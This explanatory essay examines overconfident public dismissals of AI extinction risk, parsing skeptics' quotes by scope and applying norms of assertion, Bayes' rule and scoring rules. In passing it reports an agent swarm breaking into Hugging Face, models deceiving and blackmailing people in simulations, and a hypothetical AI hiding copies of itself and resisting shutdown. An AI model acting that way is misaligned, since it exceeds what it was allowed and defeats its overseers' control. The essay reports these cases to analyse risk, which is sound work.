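# Overconfident public dismissals of AI catastrophe risk

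## The risk in dispute and what honesty asks of a public claim

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence believe it could cause human extinction, and a few have estimated the probability. Other well-known researchers, executives and writers have told the public that the chance is zero or that the idea is science fiction. A *dismissal* here is a public statement that the risk is nil, absurd, unscientific or already settled. A *skeptic* is anyone who publicly doubts that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, however sure they are. Many skeptics say only that the risk is low, which is a more modest claim than a dismissal. Judging a dismissal fairly requires some idea of what the speaker is denying and what people owe their listeners when they speak publicly about a danger.

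### Extinction, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

Extinction means that no humans are left. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers both extinction and any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which people might survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far outthinks humans across most tasks) without better safeguards, and that "most people could die" as a result. That would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

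*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as insiders' slang, and the figures are less informative than they look. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% for extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI; as high as 20% from Elon Musk; and 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that things go "really, really badly". These are estimates of different things. Hinton's figure, as Axios reports it, is for a specific outcome but has no date. Amodei's also has no date, and its outcome is vague.

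A person's estimate of AI risk can vary widely with the outcome and time limit. Extinction within ten years is one part of extinction at any time, which is one part of existential catastrophe at any time. Someone could consistently assign 5% to the first, 15% to the second and 30% to the third, and a newspaper could print any of the three as their p(doom). The number is meaningful only with a definition and a time limit. A claim's *scope* is the outcome, kind of AI and time period it covers, and much of the public quarrel comes from people changing the scope without saying so.

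Researchers generally worry about two routes to catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): people using very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, and people losing control of the AI itself. The argument about lost control is roughly that AI already does part of the work of building its successors, and if it comes to do most of that work (recursive self-improvement), its abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. Nobody yet has a reliable method for making a system much cleverer than its makers pursue what they intend (the alignment problem). Such a system could do harm without malice. In the stock example, which Singal retells in *Will AI Kill You?*, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything within reach, people included, as raw material. A system with almost any goal would also have a reason to stop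 people switching it off. Each step is open to dispute, but the people who make the argument can now cite an incident. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, found ways to coordinate that the company had not foreseen and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. This is decent evidence that agents pursuing a goal will do harmful things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they could overpower anyone.

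### From one sentence in 2023 to September 2026

An essay in *Prospect* critical of the latest warnings traces them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and, in fiction, to *Frankenstein*. The warnings reached front pages on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They wanted work on "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

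That commits a signatory to little. The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it in good faith, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble stating that people found it hard to voice concerns about the gravest risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion".

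The warnings of September 2026 were more specific. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining (the first, largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people making the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another team lead at the company, added that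 more senior employees were more concerned. Axios quoted all three posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Their chief executive then asked the industry to slow down, though not to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. He said progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, could have been catastrophic if the swarm had been more capable and no better behaved. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company with the same access as employees, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, disagreed and told CBS News that there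 was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world, as Financial Express reported.

### Four demands on a public claim

Four demands cover much of what a listener may fairly ask of any of these people. They draw on ordinary decency and on long-standing work by philosophers of language on what makes it proper to assert something.

Honesty requires believing what you say. A dealer who tells a buyer that the brakes are good, while thinking that they are worn out, has lied even if the brakes turn out to be fine. The British philosopher Paul Grice made this requirement half of his maxim of quality in his lecture "Logic and Conversation" (1975): do not say what you believe to be false.

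AI companies are accused both of exaggerating their fear of AI and of hiding it. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit them. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private. Coxon's own sincerity has better support than most. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, which suggests that he means what he says but doesn't show that he is right.

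**A claim needs grounds.** A passer-by who tells a driver, on a pure guess, that the bridge ahead is open has done something wrong even if it is open. The other half of Grice's maxim forbids saying things for which one lacks adequate evidence. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson set a strict standard, that one should assert only what one knows. One argument for this is that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any flat statement. Another is that, after a lottery draw with a million tickets but before the result is announced, you could tell a friend that her ticket "almost certainly lost", but you shouldn't tell her "Your ticket lost", because you have only the odds to go on. On Williamson's view, a tiny probability of AI catastrophe, even a correct one, does not entitle anybody to say flatly that it won't happen.

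Many philosophers find this rule too strict, because a careful speaker breaks it if bad luck misleads her. Williamson replies that she does break it but has an excuse. In "Norms of Assertion" (2007), Jennifer Lackey requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim and that she make it at least partly for that reason. The choice between the two rules hardly matters here, since a claim based on a hunch fails both.

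Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger giving a number at all. He argues that most people who hear 10% from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger also didn't explain how the killing would happen. Saying "I personally think" protects him only a little, because listeners wanted to know about the world, not his state of mind. It protects a skeptic who "personally thinks" the whole thing is nonsense just as little. Hubinger does have some evidence, including the summer's break-ins and, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, cases where researchers caught models deceiving people and, in simulations, blackmailing them. These are grounds for worrying about future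 systems, but they don't show why the risk should be "more than 10%" rather than 2% or 40%. Choosing the number takes judgement, which an outsider can't easily check.

**Confidence should match the evidence.** If a weather forecaster says "90% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ninety of them. The match between stated confidence and how often such statements come true is called *calibration*. *Overconfidence* is having more certainty than one's evidence supports, whether about disaster or safety. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked by counting repeated cases, and formal methods for grading forecasts need an outcome, so for now the only check is to compare the stated confidence with the reasons for it.

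A single probability for AI catastrophe is easy to misread. Axios observed that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. A speaker who means "I can't rule this out, and I don't think it is remote" would do better to say that. The probability may also depend on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that good choices could make it very small, though never "precisely zero". If so, any single number includes a forecast of human behaviour, and two researchers could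 agree on every technical point and still differ by a factor of five because one expects governments to act.

An honest public claim does not mislead by omission or by being vague about its scope. Suppose a seller says the cellar has been dry since March but doesn't mention the flood in February. The statement is true, but it leaves the buyer with a false belief, as the seller intended.

The September warnings show how easily this happens, even when no one intends to deceive. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes Hubinger's full follow-up, in which he says he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon went further, telling Anderson Cooper on CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher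 Quits*. Quoted alone, that sentence makes Coxon, who started the alarm, seem to be dismissing the risk. Hubinger's warning about machines that don't exist yet is similarly easy to mistake for a warning about today's chatbots if his follow-up is left out. Both men stated the scope of their claims, and anyone who repeats only part of what they said has a duty to state it too.

In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of speaker whom these demands don't quite fit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter picks words for their effect, whether or not they are true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the founders and divine guidance because he wants the crowd to think him a patriot, not because he wants to deceive anyone about history. A commentator who says "science fiction"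 because it gets a laugh may be doing the same, and so may an executive who talks about extinction because it makes his product sound powerful. Frankfurt thought such talk a greater enemy of the truth than lying, since the liar at least still cares what is true.

### Wrong, overconfident or dishonest

People who dislike a public claim tend to be quick to call it a lie, though their evidence usually supports only a lesser charge. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam will hold.

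Someone who inspects a dam thoroughly and calls it safe can still be wrong, if it breaks because of a fault no survey could have found. We need the outcome to show that she was wrong, but we can't judge her conduct from the outcome alone. With AI, we mostly don't have the outcome yet, and sometimes it won't settle much when it comes. If AI hasn't killed us all by September 2036, that will refute anyone who said it certainly would, but not Hubinger's "more than 10%", just as one dry afternoon doesn't refute a 10% chance of rain.

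Someone who never looked at a dam's spillway but swears that the dam cannot fail is overconfident. The evidence is how sure she sounded compared with what she knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. Critics can therefore call her overconfident before any flood comes, and they are still right if the dam is standing fifty years later.

Calling her dishonest requires evidence that she didn't believe what she said, such as a memo in which she reports the crack she denied in public, or a habit of repeating a figure after admitting it was false. A motive is a good reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show what they believe. Singal points out that Huang has more reasons than anyone to oppose public alarm about AI. The opposite motive applies to those at Anthropic who stood to gain from a reputation for fearsome technology just before a stock market listing that could value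 the company at $2 trillion. Personal oddity is even weaker evidence, and Singal is rightly impatient with people who dismiss safety researchers because many of them come from a subculture with unusual habits. For most public statements about AI, on either side, it takes much less evidence to show overconfidence than dishonesty.

Now suppose the engineer tells the town the dam will burst by spring. The same four questions apply: does she believe it, has she inspected the dam, is she as sure as she sounds, and has she mentioned that she means only the old section? They apply whatever the claim is about and whether or not it frightens people.

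A warning may need less evidence than a reassurance if a missed disaster would do far more harm than a needless evacuation. That affects how much evidence people need before they speak or act, but it does not justify misstating what they think. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% misstates her belief if she says 10% to get the town to evacuate or zero to keep it calm.

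## What prominent skeptics have said

Applying those demands to a skeptic starts with his exact words, which people in this debate tend to shorten when they repeat them. The table covers eight men. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs the company AMI Labs. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, an early deep-learning group. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are venture capitalists, and Sacks was advising the White House on AI when he wrote the post below. Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised the methods behind chatbots for years. The other two are Huang and Donald Trump.

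Where the table has "none" for a time limit, the speaker set no date in that remark.

| Speaker | Words | When and where | Outcome denied | Time limit | Kind of AI | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | "preposterously ridiculous" | 13 June 2023, press event in Paris | AI as a grave threat to humanity | None | Any, including AI that outsmarts people | Machines will outsmart people, but not for many years |
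| LeCun | "complete B.S." | October 2024, *Wall Street Journal* | AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity | None | Unclear; his reasons concern chatbots | Human-level AI may come by another method |
| LeCun | not worried "at all" | 1 October 2026, *Fortune* | AI wiping out humanity | None | Unspecified | None |
| LeCun | "zero concerns" | Same interview | None: the subject was rogue agents | Recent incidents | Today's agents | Blames poor design and oversight |
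| Huang | "it's complete nonsense" | July 2026, Axios | The end of humanity | None | Unspecified | None |
| Huang | "0% chance" | 18 September 2026, CBS News | The end of the world | 2030 | Unspecified | Calls safety concerns legitimate |
| Ng | "I struggle to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction" | June 2023, his newsletter | Extinction | None | Unspecified | Promises to keep an open mind |
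| Andreessen | "a profound category error" | June 2023, essay | AI deciding to kill humanity | None | Any machine | Agrees that AI will help bad people do harm |
| Sacks | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | August 2025, X | A runaway leap to superintelligence | None | The leading models of 2025 | Grants that the competition he praises may not last |
| Trump | "hoax" | September 2026 | The warnings in general | None | Unspecified | None in the word itself |
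| Pinker | "someday they will swoop out of the sky and seize our cattle" (of jet planes) | 2018, *Enlightenment Now* | Very intelligent machines turning on people | None | Future AI | Takes several other AI dangers seriously |
| Marcus | "Extinction? I don't know" | June 2023, AFP | None | None | Unspecified | Fears escalation to nuclear war |
| Marcus | "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" | 10 September 2026, his newsletter | Extinction | 2030 | Unspecified | "Many real risks"; expects superintelligence eventually |

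### What the words literally claim

Of the statements in the table, only Huang's gives a probability. He put the chance of AI catastrophe at zero, but only for a period of about four years. No skeptic quoted in the table put it at zero without a time limit.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's latest answer on extinction, which is that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That describes his state of mind and is compatible with any probability small enough not to bother him, just as many people board planes without worrying while accepting that planes sometimes crash.

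Surveys can also blur the difference between believing that AI catastrophe is impossible and not worrying about it. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that 58% of 119 chief executives polled at a Yale summit said AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried". A chief executive who put the chance at one in a thousand and wasn't worried would agree with only the second half of that answer.

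Ng's "I don't understand how" is also a statement about himself, and it is milder in context than on its own. He wrote *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his readers, the week after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. He compared the fears to old panics about elevators and cars. But he also wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", especially as he thought highly of some of the people who saw a danger. He said he would talk to people who might explain how AI could cause extinction, and would report what he learned. The letter isn't a dismissal under the definition used here.

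Ng's best-known line comes from a 2015 conference, where he said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The same sentence began, "There could be a race of killer robots in the far future". He was saying that the work was premature in 2015, but people still quote the Mars comparison as a verdict on the whole subject.

Most of the famous phrases are ridicule. A speaker who calls an idea "preposterously ridiculous" or "complete nonsense" shows how little he respects it, but doesn't say how unlikely he thinks it is, which version he means, or over what period. These phrases plainly dismiss the risk, but they are harder to check than Huang's figure of zero. A speaker faced with a counterexample can always reply that he was only talking about today's chatbots.

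In Paris in 2023, LeCun called the idea of danger from AI preposterous. At the same event, Taylor reports, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, and that experts could be trusted to keep them safe. So his dismissal included danger from AI more capable than we are.

His answer in 2024 is harder to interpret. According to TechSpot, the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he replied that this was "complete B.S." He then argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would never reach human-level intelligence, though some other method might. He may have meant that no AI will ever be smart enough to be dangerous, which seems inconsistent with what he had said in Paris. Or he may have been talking only about language models, a narrower claim that quite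 a few researchers who worry about extinction could have agreed with at the time. The narrower reading fits the rest of the interview better, but his reply is too vague to confirm it.

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker ridiculed the fear that very intelligent machines will conquer humanity. He wrote that it makes about as much sense as fearing that jet planes, now that they fly better than eagles, will start taking livestock. His reason is that being good at something is separate from wanting to harm people.

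By calling the warnings a "hoax", Trump ridiculed them and also accused the people giving them of insincerity. People can be badly wrong about AI without deceiving anyone, so that accusation needs different evidence from a claim about the risk. The word also goes further than his other remarks that month. Hong (2026) notes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, an article about Huang, that Trump rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could handle concerns about AI, which presupposes that there are some concerns to handle.

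Andreessen made the boldest claim of the eight, though in calmer language than LeCun's. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", which in philosophy means a mistake about what kind of thing something is. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. More searching won't help him, because he wrongly assumes the university is another building. If Andreessen is right, the idea of a murderous AI is the same kind of mistake, and no future advance in AI could make it real. That is a stronger claim than "0% chance" by 2030, because it has no end date.

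In another respect, Andreessen's claim is narrower than Huang's, because it covers only AI *deciding* to kill people. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen makes that decision himself, so someone could accept Andreessen's claim and still expect AI to help cause human extinction.

"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote on X, using the past tense as if the question were settled. His post argued against one story in particular, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes superintelligent. He pointed out that the best models of August 2025 were performing about equally well, which was decent evidence that no runaway had happened yet. His claim was much broader than that evidence, because many of the people he was answering had predicted trouble for later years or had given no date.

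In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) responded to Coxon's CNN interview by telling readers that they needn't worry about "that particular scenario". He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He thinks that superintelligence hasn't arrived, "though presumably true eventually". His subtitle ridicules "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but the claim in his title is limited to human extinction by 2030, so it can be checked in January 2031. A reader could accept it in full and still think extinction by 2060 is a real possibility.

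TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports Huang arguing that no researcher currently has "any reasonable ability" to create what he called "god AI". Coxon told CNN much the same. Denials about today's systems don't put a skeptic at odds with most of the people giving warnings, who are worried about future systems.

### Huang's zero and its date

Huang spoke to CBS News on 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon resigned. Its article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* quotes him as saying, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world." The "0% chance" came in his next sentence. He chose that year because he was responding to Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

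Huang's zero contradicts the belief that Coxon attributed to AI developers, since an event with no chance of happening isn't one that "could" happen. It doesn't contradict Hubinger's "more than 10%", which runs to September 2036. If people are still here on 1 January 2031, Huang will have been right about the outcome, but Hubinger's estimate won't have been disproved. Someone who heard both men on the news that month could easily have thought that one of them had to be wrong.

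The date fared unevenly over the following days:

- King (2026), in *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*, a Bloomberg story, has the year in its headline. The opening sentence then has Huang saying that AI "doesn't pose an extinction risk to humanity", at any time.
- The summary line for Hong's article in *Fortune* offers "a 0% chance" of "AI doomsday" with no year, although Hong himself quotes the full remark and puts 2030 in his first paragraph.
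- Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, for Fox Business, kept 2030 in both the headline and the summary.
- TMZ's *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance' World Will End From A.I. by 2030* (2026) kept it too, and its summary adds that there is no chance of an apocalypse, "well, at least not in the next 4 years".

A celebrity gossip site described the scope of the claim better than *Fortune*'s summary line did. Summary lines matter because search engines and social media often show them under the headline, and many people read no further.

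A small difference in transcription also affects the meaning. CBS quotes him as saying there is no chance "that's" going to be the end of the world, where "that" can only mean 2030, the year he had just mentioned. Bloomberg has "it's" instead, so someone who reads only that sentence will naturally take "it" to mean AI and miss the reference to 2030.

It is less clear that the undated versions misrepresent what Huang thinks. In a July interview with Axios (2026), he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" without giving a year. Axios ran the remark again in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), two days after Coxon resigned. Bloomberg's opening sentence may therefore be a fair summary of Huang's general position, but it is still a poor account of his number. He gave his zero in answer to a question about 2030, and people use "nonsense" for the very unlikely as well as the impossible.

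Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot'* relays a podcast from around the start of 2026 in which Huang complained that well-respected people had done damage with a "science fiction narrative". He also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, a concession he had dropped by July.

A headline can also stretch Huang's words in the opposite direction. Kundu's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know if AI will eventually destroy humanity* covers his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. According to the article, Rogan asked about Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, and Huang gave no direct answer but made it clear that he didn't believe the stories of apocalypse. His remark that nobody knows was a reply to a different question, on national security, and concerned how AI would affect people's lives and world politics.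 Someone who read only the headlines would think Huang had gone from not knowing to complete certainty. In the quotations, he is scornful of doom talk throughout and puts a number on the risk for one particular year.

The claims that Huang was denying were also repeated without their qualifications. On 23 September the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives this as Hinton's chance that AI causes societal collapse, while another Axios article lists the same range as his chance of extinction. These are very different forecasts, because a society can collapse and leave billions of people alive. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science". As Scribner points out, Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", so the two men agree about the quality of the number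 more than the exchange suggests. Calling a number a guess doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower, so Huang's objection doesn't support a figure of zero.

### What LeCun had "zero concerns" about

In the headline of Forlini's *Fortune* article, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the text, Forlini applies that phrase to his view of the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and reports separately that extinction doesn't worry him "at all". The text is better evidence than the headline because Forlini, who interviewed him, connects each phrase to its subject there, while the headline reduces a long conversation to one line. On that evidence, "zero concerns" referred to the incidents.

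A version of the interview that merged two of LeCun's answers spread within a day. On 2 October, Blanco (2026), in *Yann LeCun llama 'deluded' y 'crazy' a Dario Amodei*, told Spanish-speaking readers that LeCun had "zero concerns" about existential risk from AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, drew on the same interview that day but kept the two answers separate.

The slip distorts LeCun's view of extinction less than a missing date distorts Huang's 0%, since someone who isn't worried "at all" about extinction could fairly be described as having no concerns about it. But the phrase now puts "zero" next to "extinction", two weeks after Huang gave his figure, and a hurried reader may conclude that LeCun also put the probability at zero, though he gave no probability in either answer.

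Merging LeCun's two claims also hides the stranger one, which concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike extinction, the attack has already happened, and his explanation of it is not very reassuring. He said the incidents were "totally preventable", that the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running AI safely) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. These criticisms themselves express concern. Most likely, LeCun is not worried about the agents turning against people, since he thinks they did exactly what they had been asked to do, but is quite worried about the companies running them.

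In an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called extinction fears "extremely destructive" because some high school students were becoming depressed about them. This claim about the fear's effect on people could be true whether or not the fear is justified, so it shouldn't count as a denial of the risk.

### Dangers the skeptics accept

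Marcus has worried about AI for as long as he has doubted the risk of extinction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and two months later he declined to sign the extinction statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). That article and Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* are versions of the same AFP story. In it he describes a scenario in which people use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel ends "in nuclear war or something like that". He also expected disinformation to decide elections. On extinction, he said only that he didn't know.

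"Overblown" is a fair word for that position because it means that others exaggerate the risk, not that there is none. But CGTN's editors put ChatGPT in the headline, while the statement Marcus had declined to sign was about AI in general. It is easy to doubt that a chatbot from 2023 could kill everyone, and that doubt doesn't imply any view about other AI systems.

By September 2026 Marcus had become more scornful of extinction scenarios and more alarmed about AI companies. He wrote that the help OpenAI and Anthropic have received might turn out to be among "the worst things humanity has ever done", because of the power it concentrates in them. He also defended Coxon against what he called lies about his career, and considered him a useful source on what people inside the labs believe, but not on how a machine would kill everyone. It would be wrong to list Marcus simply as someone who denies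 that AI is dangerous.

Pinker, too, takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously as dangers. Such agents are close to what many safety researchers fear, but on a smaller scale. He disagrees with those researchers about whether such losses of control could grow into machines ruling or exterminating people.

The risks Ng listed in 2023 were more familiar: bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. Andreessen agreed in his essay that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and he thought the greatest risk was China winning global dominance in AI. That is a large danger, but the way to avoid it is to build AI faster, and the people he was criticising mostly wanted to slow down.

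Huang takes AI safety more seriously than his reputation suggests. According to Hong, he told CBS that concerns about safety are legitimate and that companies should put engineering resources into it. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Klein labs shouldn't release models they can't control, and that he supported auditors. In saying so, he conceded that a lab might be unable to control its own model. According to a Chinese account of the interview by Dong Jing of Wallstreetcn, Huang said that Nvidia spends 80% of its research and development on checking that its chips work. He estimated that AI labs spend about 80% on making models more capable and 20% on evaluating their safety, and he thought that this ratio should gradually reverse. Some of the researchers he calls alarmists would welcome that change. He disagrees with many of them about new laws, which he considers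 unnecessary because companies are already liable for the damage they cause.

LeCun comes closest to agreeing with the safety researchers about that leaky sandbox. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher complained the same week about the labs' grasp of cybersecurity, calling it one of the main reasons why AI may cause "great harm to the world". LeCun agrees that the security is bad, and he thinks competent engineers would have fixed it.

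## What it means to put the risk at zero, or to refuse a number

People often say "zero" to mean "too small to bother with", which is fine in conversation. In probability theory, zero is a different kind of claim from "one in a billion", because anyone who really holds it has ruled out ever changing their mind.

### Why no evidence can move a zero

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and E a piece of evidence:

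P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability somebody gives H before seeing the evidence E. P(H | E) is the probability they should give H afterwards, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence is if H is true.

Suppose a woman starts with a 0.01% probability that the danger of AI catastrophe is real. Investigators then discover that an AI model has been running hidden copies of itself on stolen computers for a year. She thinks such a discovery had a 50% chance of turning up if the danger is real and a 0.5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 100 to 1. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is 0.00005 / 0.00505, or about 1%. A second independent discovery of the same strength would raise it to about 50%, and a third to about 99%.

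A man who starts with a probability of zero will stay at zero whatever the investigators find, even after a hundred discoveries, because Bayes' rule multiplies his starting probability by the likelihood of the evidence. He needn't be stubborn, since he is applying the rule correctly from a bad starting point.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley called the lesson "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley reserved zero for logical impossibilities, such as a married bachelor. Andreessen's "category error" is the one famous dismissal that might qualify, because zero would be the right number if the idea of a murderous AI really were a confusion of concepts. But people also make mistakes about which ideas are confused, so even Andreessen should allow some chance that he is wrong.

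Most people who say zero probably don't mean it strictly. They would change their minds if drones were hunting people through the streets on an AI's orders, which means that their real figure is above zero and they are rounding down. Rounded to the nearest whole number, "0%" covers everything below half a percent, so a listener can't tell how small a risk the speaker has in mind. With eight billion people alive, a half-percent chance of extinction amounts to 40 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

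Someone who gives a low figure can at least revise it. Noah Smith, an economics writer, gave a p(doom) of 0.1% in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. When Smith returned to the show in 2026, he had raised his estimate sharply.

### Grading a forecast of zero

Forecasters grade one another with *scoring rules*, formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 100% to the actual outcome scores zero, and the score grows without limit as the probability given to that outcome shrinks towards zero.

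| Forecast of catastrophe | Penalty if it doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 |

If no catastrophe comes, a forecaster who said zero beats one who said 0.1% by only a thousandth of a point. If it does come, the one who said 0.1% gets a bad score, but the one who said zero gets an infinite penalty that no number of correct forecasts can offset. Under this rule, saying zero when you believe 0.1% therefore risks an infinite penalty for a tiny gain. The rule treats alarm in the same way. If nothing happens, a forecast of 99% loses 4.6 points, and a forecast of certain catastrophe gets the infinite penalty.

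Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are skeptical of extinction forecasts, acknowledge this asymmetry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They note that the forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score partly because of it. But the infinite penalty is specific to that score. The Brier score, a popular alternative, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of zero gets a penalty of 1 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, so rounding down to zero makes almost no difference. The case against zero rests more on Bayes' rule than on any scoring rule.

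After an extinction, nobody would be left to record the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero. People can score that forecast only if they survive, in which case it gets a perfect score. A skeptic who has said "zero this year" every year for three years has an unbroken record, but even if the risk had been 5% a year, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving all three years. His record is therefore only slight evidence for his view.

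Scoring doesn't catch exaggeration of tiny risks either, which is a good point Narayanan and Kapoor make in the skeptics' favour. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Someone could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career, and nobody could prove it from her record.

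### When the reassuring argument is wrong

A skeptic usually has an argument, and the argument might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built this possibility into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument holds. The total also includes the risk if it doesn't.

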